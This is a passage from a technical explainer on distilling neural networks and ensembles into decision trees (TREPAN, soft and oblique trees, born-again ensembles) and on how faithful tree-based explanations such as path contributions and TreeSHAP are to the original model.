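
R² is a common measure of fidelity for numerical outputs. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the teacher's outputs. That variance is 7.25 here.

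Most tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose each split for its immediate benefit and never revisit it. This can fail when features interact. Suppose the teacher returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Splitting on either feature leaves an average output of 0.5 on both sides, so an algorithm that stops when no split helps will return a single leaf, even though a two-level tree would match the teacher exactly.

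### Choosing the inputs

On the correlated data from earlier, which contain only (0,0) and (1,1), one split on either feature reproduces f perfectly, with leaves of 0 and 7. If the algorithm splits on x1, the tree returns 7 at (1,0), where f returns 1, and 0 at (0,1), where f returns 2. Its mean squared error over all four inputs is 10, which is higher than the error from always predicting 2.5.

A tree trained on real outcomes can learn only from observed examples, but a tree distilled from a network can also learn from new inputs, because the network can label any input. The extra examples are useful because each split divides the data. After ten levels of even splits, 10,000 training examples leave about ten per node, too few to choose the next split reliably.

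TREPAN, an early algorithm that Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries the network while the tree grows. In their experiments, it used at least 1,000 labelled inputs to choose each split. When too few training examples reached a node, it generated more by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root.

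TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. It expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 10 percent of inputs and agrees with the network on 70 percent of them scores 0.03. It comes before a node that receives 40 percent of inputs and agrees on 95 percent, which scores 0.02. A node stays a leaf once TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class, and the whole tree could have at most 15 splits.

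A split can combine several conditions. A lender's tree might test whether at least two of these three hold: the applicant has missed two or more payments, earns less than $30,000, and has been in her job for less than a year. One such split replaces several single-condition splits, but the reader has to keep all three conditions in mind.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees from the true labels:

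| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

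The distilled trees were smaller and more accurate, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for promoters, which are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. On that task the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are only two classes, the share of examples that both got wrong can be calculated from their accuracies and how often they agreed. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent of the examples, and both were wrong on just under 4 percent. Someone using the tree to find the network's errors would therefore miss more than half of them.

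TREPAN draws each feature separately, much as the marginal approach to Shapley values does. With the correlated data above, it would generate the points (1,0) and (0,1), which would show that f requires both features. It would also use splits on impossible applicants, such as 22-year-olds who have been in the same job for 30 years.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, draw inputs from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data, each covering one cluster of examples. Features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters have different centres, so the mixture preserves some of the correlation between features. On the correlated data, it could place one cluster at (0,0) and another at (1,1). The algorithm would then draw few inputs near (1,0), and the tree could be badly wrong there without losing much fidelity.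 This is acceptable if the tree only has to explain ordinary cases, but not if people will use it to ask what happens when only one feature changes.

Their algorithm also draws inputs efficiently. An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang, draws from the whole distribution and discards every input that does not reach the given node. At a depth of ten with even splits, it discards all but about one in a thousand. Bastani and colleagues instead calculate how much of each Gaussian lies within the node's limits and sample only from that part. The resulting trees are more stable. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model with 2,000 samples per node, an average of 52 percent of corresponding nodes had the same split, compared with 22 percent for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the averages were 67 and 25 percent.

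With enough samples, the extracted tree provably converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would produce from unlimited data. This result addresses sampling error. It does not guarantee that the greedy tree imitates the teacher well, which depends on the teacher and the tree's size.

In their tests, the method beat CART, another standard algorithm, on every problem, though often by a small margin. For a random forest (a large group of trees that vote) trained on breast cancer data, fidelity was 0.957 for their tree and 0.945 for CART's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a forest trained on prostate cancer data, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818.

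Small differences in fidelity can have large effects. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) uses decision trees to imitate a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Two trees, each limited to 31 nodes, chose the same action as the policy in 86.8 and 83.8 percent of test states. When the trees controlled the cart, the first earned a reward of 190.0 and the second only 35.6, compared with 200 for the original policy. Average agreement counts every state equally, but a single wrong action in a critical state can make the pole fall.

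The same paper shows that a small tree can leave out a feature that affects the model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades, and gender appeared in seven of the trees. The other three forests' average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20, compared with 0.31 to 0.70 for the forests whose trees included gender. Part of these gaps may come from other features that differ between the two groups. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat a feature's absence from a distilled tree as proof that the model ignores it.

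### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use a different kind of tree, which they train all at once by gradient descent. They fix the tree's size in advance. Each internal node i has one weight for every input feature, and it sends an input x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β·(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)).

Here wᵢ is the list of weights, bᵢ is a bias and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A larger β pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, making the node's decision closer to a hard yes or no.

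The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If an input goes right at the root with probability 0.9 and right again with probability 0.8, it reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.72. Each leaf ℓ has a learned probability distribution over the classes, Q^ℓ. Frosst and Hinton call such a leaf a "bigot" because, after training, this distribution is the same for every input.

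The tree can make a prediction by averaging the distributions of all its leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, or by using only the most probable leaf. Averaging is slightly more accurate, but it makes every node in the tree contribute to every prediction. Frosst and Hinton therefore use the most probable leaf, so the explanation in a tree of depth 8 consists of 8 nodes instead of 255.

Training minimises a weighted average of the leaves' errors. In the form that their description implies, the loss for one input is

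L(x) = −Σ P^ℓ(x) · Σ Tₖ · log Q^ℓₖ,

where the first sum runs over the leaves and the second over the classes, P^ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, and Tₖ is the target probability of class k. (The printed formula takes another logarithm of the whole sum, but the sum is never positive, so that logarithm is undefined.) Suppose an input of class 1 goes to the right-hand leaf with probability 0.9 and to the left-hand leaf with probability 0.1, and that the leaves give class 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is −(0.9·log 0.8 + 0.1·log 0.2), or about 0.36. Nearly half of it comes from the left-hand leaf, even though the input seldom goes there. The loss thus penalises each leaf for its own errors, which suits a tree whose predictions come from one leaf.

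Without a further term, training tended to get stuck. Some nodes sent almost every input the same way, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and gives gradient descent little to work with. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for each node,

−λ·(0.5·log αᵢ + 0.5·log(1 − αᵢ)),

where αᵢ is the average probability of going right among inputs that reach the node, and λ sets the strength. The bracketed expression contributes 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 if 99 percent go one way. Near the bottom of the tree an uneven split may be correct, since a node there may only have to separate a common class from a rare one. They therefore halve the penalty at each level down, which improved accuracy.

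The tree learns from targets that combine the true labels with the network's predictions. Its test accuracy lies between that of the network and that of a soft tree trained on the labels alone:

| Dataset | Network | Soft tree, labels only | Soft tree, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect4, board positions | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |
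| Letter, measurements of printed capitals | 95.9% (several networks) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

On MNIST, distillation closes about half of the gap to the network, but on Letter only about a sixth.

Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the tree agrees with the network, but the accuracies of the two models limit the possible range. On MNIST, the tree misclassifies 3.24 percent of the test images and the network 0.79 percent. If the tree repeats all of the network's mistakes, they agree on 97.55 percent of images. If they never make a mistake on the same image, they agree on 95.97 percent. On Letter, agreement must lie between 76.9 and 85.1 percent, so the tree differs from its teachers on at least one letter in seven. When the teachers are right, a large share of the tree's paths would explain a classification that the teachers did not make.

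Frosst and Hinton use the tree as the model at test time, and the network only helps to train it. The path through the tree is therefore the actual reason for the decision, and their purpose doesn't require the tree to be faithful to the network. They say the tree "works in a completely different way". It is less accurate than the network, by 2.45 percentage points on MNIST and almost 15 on Letter. People who cite the method as an explanation of a network that stays in use need a measurement of how often the tree and the network agree, which the paper does not provide.

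A soft tree's readability depends on its nodes. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so each node has 784 weights, and a path of 8 nodes has 6,272. Frosst and Hinton display each node's weights as an image, which sometimes makes them interpretable. One node low in a tree separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where a 3 would have to close to become an 8. In Connect4, the first node separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

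Such pictures depend on the features having positions in space, which is why Frosst and Hinton chose mostly spatial datasets. If a node weighs 40 facts about a loan applicant, its weights form a linear formula with 40 terms, and eight such formulas in a row are much harder to follow than eight questions about income or missed payments. To learn which facts sent the applicant down the right branch, a reader would need to divide the node's weighted sum among its features, which is itself a feature attribution.

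One compromise, from *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026), is to fit an ordinary tree to a model's outputs around one input, convert it to a network with soft splits, and then adjust it by gradient descent. The paper reports consistently higher fidelity than linear models and ordinary trees on tabular data. The resulting splits are gradual, so the original tree's questions become approximate.

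### Oblique splits and formulas in the leaves

A node that splits on a weighted sum of several features is called oblique because its boundary can slant across the input space. An ordinary tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of splits on single features. Oblique trees can therefore be much smaller, and a person may still be able to read their nodes if most of the weights are zero.

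In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) train such trees with tree alternating optimization, an algorithm that keeps the tree's structure fixed and improves one node at a time. For each input that reaches a node, the algorithm checks which branch would currently give the lower loss, then fits a linear classifier that sends inputs to the better branch. A penalty on the size of the weights drives many of them to zero, and a node whose weights are all zero is pruned.

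The tree replaces only the later layers of the network. Its inputs are the network's own internal features, which are the outputs of a layer partway through. For VGG16, an image network with 8,192 such features and a test error of 6.79 percent on 16 classes, a tree with 39 nodes had an error of 7.90 percent. CART produced a tree with 1,381 nodes from the same features, with an error of 21.2 percent. On MNIST, a tree with 27 nodes trained on the features of the network LeNet5 had an error of 1.67 percent, while a tree with 75 nodes trained on raw pixels had an error of 5.69 percent.

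"Sparse" is relative here. The 39-node tree has 19 splits and uses 1,366 different features, or at least 72 per split on average. A smaller version, with one leaf for each of the 16 classes, uses 408 features over 15 splits, but its error is 9.56 percent. Each feature is the output of a neuron whose meaning is usually unknown, so the hardest part of the network remains unexplained.

Hada and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a tree that imitates a network is not the same as interpreting the network. They therefore test the tree's implications on the network itself. If the tree's weights suggest that changing certain neurons will cause every image to be classified as "Siberian husky", they change those neurons in the network and see how it classifies the images. For most images in both the training and test sets, the network's classifications changed as the tree predicted. This is stronger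 evidence of faithfulness than agreement on unaltered images, because two models can agree on ordinary inputs while relying on different features.

Hada and colleagues trained the trees on the true labels. They argue that this is equivalent to training on the network's predictions, since the network made almost no errors on the training data. This would not work for a network with many training errors, because the tree would learn the correct labels instead of the network's mistakes, which it should reproduce.

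Model-based trees keep simple splits but put a small model, usually a linear one, in each leaf. In the running example, the output is x1 where x2 is 0 and 2 + 5·x1 where x2 is 1. A tree that splits once on x2 and has a line in each leaf therefore reproduces f exactly, whereas the two-leaf tree with constant outputs had an error of 3.25. The split captures the interaction, and each leaf shows the effect of x1 for one value of x2.

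The advantage shrinks when the interaction is smooth. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested four algorithms on data from x1 + 4·x2 + 3·x2·x3, with features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of x2 is 4 + 3·x3, which changes continuously, so no finite number of leaves with linear models can match it exactly. The interaction accounts for 15 percent of the variance. If the tree cuts the range of x3 into k equal slices, each with its own linear model, a short calculation puts the unexplained share at 0.15/k². The measured values fit this well:

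| Average leaves (algorithm SLIM, linear teacher) | R² on test data |
|---|---|
| 2.06 | 0.9631 |
| 12.11 | 0.9958 |
| 15.70 | 0.9993 |

A tree with two leaves already explains 96 percent of the variance, which might be enough for a summary. But it shows only two slopes for x2, about 2.5 and 5.5, while the teacher's slope ranges from 1 to 7. A tree with sixteen leaves comes much closer to the teacher but gives the reader sixteen formulas to compare.

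The choice of algorithm also affects the tree's size, fidelity and stability. In a second test, the effects of some features changed abruptly at certain values of others, so a tree with a linear model in each of four regions could describe the function completely. SLIM and GUIDE produced trees with four leaves. The other two algorithms, MOB and CTree, tended to split on a feature that did not define the regions, so they needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity. With smooth interactions, however, MOB and CTree tended to give more stable trees. When the data have many interacting numerical features, Herbinger and colleagues recommend comparing model-based trees with models that directly include a few interaction terms.

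### Trees that match an ensemble exactly

If the teacher is a group of trees, one tree can match it on every possible input. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer look for the smallest such tree. They borrow the name from Breiman and Shang, whose trees only approximate the teacher.

An exact match is possible because an ensemble's splits cut the input space into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and the ensemble's prediction is constant within each. If feature j has hⱼ different thresholds, the number of cells is the product of (hⱼ + 1) over all features. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells.

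The algorithm works on regions made up of adjacent cells. A region in which every cell has the same answer needs no splits, so its depth is 0. For any other region, the minimum depth is

1 + max(depth of the left part, depth of the right part),

taken over the best possible split. The algorithm stores the result for each region so that it can reuse it, and it skips splits that cannot improve on the best one so far.

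In the worst case the search is infeasible. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. Even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that the running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features, and that a faster heuristic keeps the match exact but may give a larger tree than necessary. These are worst-case results, but Vidal and colleagues found provably optimal trees for many practical datasets. Vidal and Ferry make a similar point about hard optimisation problems in general, noting that standard solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

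An exact tree may still be unreadable. Its depth can equal the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees, although Vidal and colleagues found that it is usually less. Suppose eleven trees each test a different yes-or-no feature, and the majority decides. This ensemble is easy to describe in one sentence, but an equivalent single tree needs 924 leaves. It has to keep testing features until one side has six votes, and it can count votes only by giving each combination its own path.

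The born-again tree also matches the forest only on the winning class. It gives the same answer whether 51 percent or 99 percent of the forest's trees vote to reject an applicant. A lender that reports a probability of default would need a tree that reproduces the share of votes, which usually takes more leaves.

A decision tree can seldom reproduce a neural network exactly, because a tree with constant leaves has finitely many outputs, while a network's output usually varies continuously with its input. Converting a tree into a network is easy. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe how any tree with K leaves becomes a network with K − 1 neurons in its first hidden layer, one for each split, and K in its second, one for each leaf.

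### Fidelity against size in recent work

A larger tree can always fit its training labels at least as well, but recent results show that the labels can limit fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network that reconfigures a power grid. A single tree with 199 nodes chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states, while a random forest with 190,628 nodes did so in 63.3 percent.

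The likely cause is how Dmitruka and Freivalds labelled the data. For each state they drew three actions at random from the network's probabilities, instead of recording the most probable action. If that action has a probability of 40 percent, all three draws miss it about 22 percent of the time. They suggest that the forest averaged over these inconsistent labels while the small tree settled on the most common ones. When they counted a match among the top three actions, agreement rose to 99.9 percent for the tree and 93.8 percent for the forest. So the tree usually chose a good action, but in about one state in five it would explain a different action from the network's most probable one.

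The arrangement of the nodes matters as well as their number. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared soft trees that had 3, 7, 15 or 31 decision nodes. Full trees have the same depth everywhere, while asymmetric trees grow step by step where more nodes are needed. With enough nodes, asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's average reward than full trees of the same size. Reward measures fidelity only indirectly, because two controllers can earn the same reward through different actions.

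Trees for harder tasks quickly become too large to read as a whole. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees have about 1,800 splits per agent at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Their size matters less for formal verification, where software checks the tree against a specification. For human readers, the paper reports how often each feature appears in a split, but this is a list of feature importances, which a tree was supposed to improve on. The distance to the nearest target is used in 18 percent of splits, the number of communication links in 12 percent and the distance to the boundary in 9 percent.

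A single path remains short even in a large tree. With a maximum depth of 15, no decision depends on more than 15 conditions. *ReasonX* (2026) explains each prediction by the conditions on its path and gives each leaf a fidelity, the estimated probability that the original model makes the same prediction there. A reader can then see whether the applicant's leaf is reliable, which the average fidelity over the whole tree would not show.

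The size of a tree also depends on the features it receives. For example, a quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has real solutions when b² is at least 4ac. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), networks that received only the coefficients classified 99.3 percent of quadratics correctly, while trees that received the ratio b²/(ac) classified all of them correctly with a threshold near 4. A tree that splits on a, b and c separately would need many splits to approximate the same curved boundary, so someone has to know or discover the right ratio before the tree can be small. Even then, the tree shows only that the ratio is enough to predict the answer, and a network that learned from the raw coefficients may reach that answer in another way.

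## What a tree's explanation adds up to

A decision tree's explanation of a prediction is the list of conditions on the input's path through the tree. These conditions can also yield attributions, because each node has a mean, the average output of the training inputs that reach it.

### Path contributions

Let m₀ be the mean at the root, m₁ the mean at the next node on an input's path, and so on down to the leaf's mean m_D, which is the tree's prediction g(x). Then

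g(x) = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (m_D − m_{D−1}),

because every intermediate mean cancels. Each bracket is a path contribution, and it goes to the feature that the tree splits on at that point. A feature that appears twice on the path gets the sum of its two changes, and a feature that doesn't appear gets zero. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, credit this method to Saabas.

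Suppose the mean in the lender's tree is 10 percent at the root, 21 percent among applicants with two or more missed payments, and 28 percent at the rejected applicant's leaf. Missed payments then contribute +11 points and income contributes +7. These contributions are complete for the tree, since 11 + 7 = 28 − 10, but the lender's model gave the applicant 30 percent.

### The residual

To explain the original model f, the sum needs one more term, the tree's residual at that input:

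f(x) = root mean + sum of path contributions + residual

For the running example at (1,1), with all four inputs equally likely, the terms are:

| Tree | Root mean | x1 | x2 | Tree's output | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split on x2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Split on x2, then on x1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Split on x1, then on x2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The one-split tree attributes points only to x2 and leaves 2.5 points unexplained. The formula for f shows that x1 is involved, but readers can't infer this from the tree and the residual, which would be the same if the teacher used a third feature, x3, in place of x1. Rescaling x2's contribution to cover the gap would raise it to 4.5 points, although x2's Shapley value is 2.5. An explanation should therefore list the residual on its own line: missed payments, +11; income, +7; not explained by the tree, +2.

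The average residual does not reveal the problem either. Each leaf returns the mean of its training targets, so the residuals average zero over the training inputs. In the one-split tree, the residuals are −2.5 at (0,1) and 2.5 at (1,1), which cancel.

### The order of the splits

The tree that splits on x2 and then on x1 reproduces f exactly and attributes 2.5 points to x1 and 2 to x2. The Shapley values of f with the same background are 2 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. Both explanations are complete and describe the same function, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

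Path contributions reflect only one order of adding the features, the order of the splits. Averaging the contributions from the two full trees gives the Shapley values, (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2 for x1 and (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for x2.

Using a single order of features can make a feature's credit fall when its effect grows. Lundberg and colleagues show this with two small models of disease risk. In the first, the risk is 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough and 0 otherwise. The mean risk is 20, and the tree splits on fever first, so a patient with both symptoms gets 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. The second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, which makes the tree split on cough first. The same patient now gets 40 points for fever, and the credit for cough falls from 40 to 25. The Shapley value of cough instead rises from 30 to 35.

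They also asked 34 people how they would divide the 60 points in the first model. Most often people split the points equally, as Shapley values do, and least often they gave cough more, as path contributions do. This suggests that people find equal credit intuitive in a symmetric case, but it doesn't test whether they would draw correct conclusions from either set of numbers.

The bias grows with depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that when the output depends on several conditions all being true, splits near the root get much less credit than splits near the leaves. With five yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be true or false, the mean output doubles at each split along the path where all five are true, from 1/32 to 1. The first feature gets 1/32 and the last gets 1/2, although the five are interchangeable.

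### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for a tree or an ensemble of trees. To find the value of a set of known features, the original version goes down the tree, following the input's branch wherever a split uses a known feature. At other splits, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the node's training inputs. For either full tree at (1,1), knowing only x1 gives ½·1 + ½·7 = 4 and knowing only x2 gives ½·2 + ½·7 = 4.5. TreeSHAP therefore returns 2 for x1 and 2.5 for x2 in both trees.

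Tree SHAP tracks what proportion of the feature sets of each size reaches each leaf, so it doesn't have to go through the sets one at a time. Lundberg and colleagues report that it can explain a prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

However, the original version removes the dependence on split order only when the features are independent. Suppose that 40 percent of the data are (0,0), 40 percent are (1,1), and the other two inputs make up 10 percent each. The mean output is then 3.1, and the attributions at (1,1) have to sum to 3.9:

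| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions, x2 first | 1 | 2.9 |
| Path contributions, x1 first | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Original TreeSHAP, x2 first | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| Original TreeSHAP, x1 first | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Conditional Shapley values, either tree | 1.85 | 2.05 |

When the tree splits on x2 first and x1 is unknown, TreeSHAP accounts for the correlation by averaging over the inputs with x2 = 1, of which 80 percent have x1 = 1. When x2 is unknown, it ignores the correlation and uses the even split at the root, although 80 percent of the inputs with x1 = 1 also have x2 = 1. The other tree, which splits on x1 first, does the reverse. The resulting attributions are neither marginal nor conditional, and the feature at the root gets more credit.

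*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom et al., 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function and separate the data almost equally well at the first split, so a training algorithm could easily produce either. For at least 27 percent of the data, the original TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same feature gets a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in another with identical predictions.

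A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, estimates marginal Shapley values from a background dataset. Its results depend only on the function the tree computes. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and Filom and colleagues note that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. For a single surrogate tree, this takes little time.

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, estimate conditional values instead. They fit a tree to the original model's outputs, with a small additive model in each leaf. At every split, they also train classifiers that use the known features to predict which branch an input takes. In the example above, such a classifier would learn that x2 is 1 for 80 percent of the inputs with x1 = 1, which corrects the calculation at the root. In their simulations, this method was more accurate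 than several existing ones, but it needs extra models, each with its own errors.

None of these versions removes the residual. For the one-split tree in the original example, where all four inputs are equally likely, TreeSHAP attributes 0 to x1 and 2 to x2, and the residual is still 2.5.

### Surrogate values and model values

The original model f equals the surrogate g plus the residual r at every input. Shapley values are linear in the model, so f's Shapley values are g's plus r's. At (1,1), the one-split tree's values are (0, 2) and the residual's are (2, 0.5), which add up to f's values of (2, 2.5).

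The residual can be divided among the features, but this requires running the original model on other inputs. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes work by Witter and colleagues that calculates Shapley values on tree surrogates and then corrects for the residuals by random sampling. *SurrogateSHAP*'s own method, which deals with contributors of training data to image generators, fits boosted trees to the measured value of different groups of contributors and applies TreeSHAP to the trees without such a correction. Its error analysis treats the surrogate's error as a separate term.

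A tree's attributions can differ from the model's even at an input where the tree's residual is zero. The tree trained only on (0,0) and (1,1), which splits on x1, has no residual at either input. At (1,1), it attributes 3.5 to x1 and 0 to x2. The marginal Shapley values of f are 1.5 and 2, so the tree's attribution is 2 points too high for x1 and 2 points too low for x2. These errors come from the tree's residuals at (1,0) and (0,1), because the marginal calculation also uses the outputs at those inputs.

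### Contributions in a soft tree

How to read contributions from a soft tree depends on how the tree makes predictions. If it uses its most probable leaf, one can follow the path to that leaf as before, but each node's mean is now an average over the training inputs, weighted by their probabilities of reaching the node.

If the tree averages all its leaves, every node contributes:

g(x) = root mean + Σ Pᵢ(x) · (pᵢ(x) − αᵢ) · (mᵣ − mₗ)

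Here Pᵢ(x) is the probability that x reaches node i, pᵢ(x) is the probability that it then goes right, αᵢ is the average probability of going right among the inputs that reach the node, and mᵣ and mₗ are the means of the right and left branches. The derivation uses the same cancellation as for an ordinary tree, but weights each change by the probability of reaching the node.

For example, suppose the tree that splits once on x2, with leaves of 0.5 and 4.5, sends inputs to the right with probability 0.9 when x2 = 1 and 0.1 when x2 = 0. At (1,1), the root contributes (0.9 − 0.5)·(4.5 − 0.5) = 1.6, so the output is 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1 and the residual is 2.9.

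These contributions belong to nodes rather than features. The node in this example uses only x2. When a node weighs every feature, as in Frosst and Hinton's trees, a second attribution method has to divide the node's contribution among the features. Shapley values can do this for any soft tree, and Integrated Gradients can do it if the tree averages its leaves.

### Which people get the large residuals

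A surrogate with high average fidelity may still be inaccurate for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and distilled each into a sparse decision tree and an additive model. The table shows how far the surrogate's agreement with the original fell below its average for the worst-off group, in percentage points:

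| Prediction (groups) | Network, additive | Network, tree | Logistic regression, additive | Logistic regression, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 13.5 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the gaps are small, but on the bar exam data, both surrogates imitate the network much less well for one racial group than they do on average. The minority group did not always get the worst explanations. Additive surrogates did well on logistic regression, which is additive until its final step converts the score to a probability.

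Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result relevant to using a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions. Since f = g + r, the original's gap equals the surrogate's gap plus the difference between the groups' average residuals. If the groups are the inputs with x1 = 1 and x1 = 0, the average of f is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The one-split tree averages 2.5 for both, so it shows no gap. The 3-point difference is entirely in the residuals, which average 1.5 and −1.5.

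These gaps are hard to remove. Giving each group equal weight in the tree's training data did not reduce them significantly overall. On the bar exam data, training a fairer network reduced the average gap between groups in the tree's agreement with the network from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the gap in AUROC, which measures how well the tree's scores separate the network's two classes, rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

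SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used all the features. This follows from completeness and does not show that the attributions are equally informative for each group. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, SHAP had gaps too.

### Different trees from the same model

Even with a fixed teacher, the tree can depend on which random inputs the distillation draws. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, trained one random forest on simulated data and distilled it 100 times, with new random inputs each time. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95 percent of inputs, but their structures varied. All 100 runs gave the same structure only when the algorithm could draw up to a million inputs per node. The larger samples hardly improved fidelity, so high fidelity is not evidence that another run would give the same tree.

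The instability comes from splits that are almost equally good. The algorithm estimates the probability that a different split would score best on a fresh sample, and draws more inputs until that probability is low. If the probability is 0.3 after 1,000 inputs, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 6,000 inputs in total. If the probability is 0.45 after 1,000 inputs, the same reduction to 0.1 takes about 100,000.

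Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also used the method to shorten an 88-question test for depression. With the resulting tree, a patient answers at most five questions, and the result agrees with the full test and its forest 90 percent of the time. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs, with up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, although the data came from only 836 patients.

Chance differences between distilled trees matter less if the tree replaces the model, but a tree meant to explain the teacher should be reproducible. Interventional TreeSHAP removes these differences from the attributions only when the trees compute the same function. Two trees that each agree with the teacher on 95 percent of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10 percent, and their attributions can differ even where their predictions match.

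### A bound from the distillation error

*Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento et al., 2023) proves a limit on how unfaithful a surrogate's explanation can be to the original model. The method explains graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as whether an account in a network of Bitcoin traders is trustworthy. The surrogate is a linear graph network, and the explanation weights each node by its importance to the prediction.

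They measure unfaithfulness by applying these weights to the graph and seeing how far the prediction moves. They average this distance over the original graph and several copies with noise added to the node features. If the student's output is always within α of the teacher's, then

unfaithfulness to the teacher ≤ γ·D + 2α.

The first term bounds how unfaithful the explanation is to the student. D measures how much the weights change the connections the student uses for that node, and γ depends on the student's parameters, the node features and the noise.

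The second term comes from the triangle inequality. Applying the explanation changes the teacher's output by at most the change in the student's output plus the gaps between the two models' outputs before and after. Each gap is at most α.

This part of the proof works for any student and teacher, including trees. The one-split tree gives x1 no credit. Suppose we test this explanation by changing x1 from 1 to 0 at (1,1). The tree's output does not change, and its largest residual is 2.5, so f can change by at most 2·2.5 = 5. f changes by exactly 5, from 7 to 2, so the bound cannot be tighter in general.

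The same argument applies to Shapley values. If the surrogate is within α of the original on every input used in the calculation, each marginal contribution is wrong by at most 2α, and so is each Shapley value.

The assumption about α is the weak point. It has to hold for altered inputs as well as the original ones, but distillation usually minimises the error only on the original inputs. For example, the tree that learned from (0,0) and (1,1) and split on x1 has no error on its training data. Changing x2 from 1 to 0 at (1,1) lowers f from 7 to 1 but leaves the tree's output the same, because the tree doesn't use x2, so α cannot be 0 once altered inputs are included.

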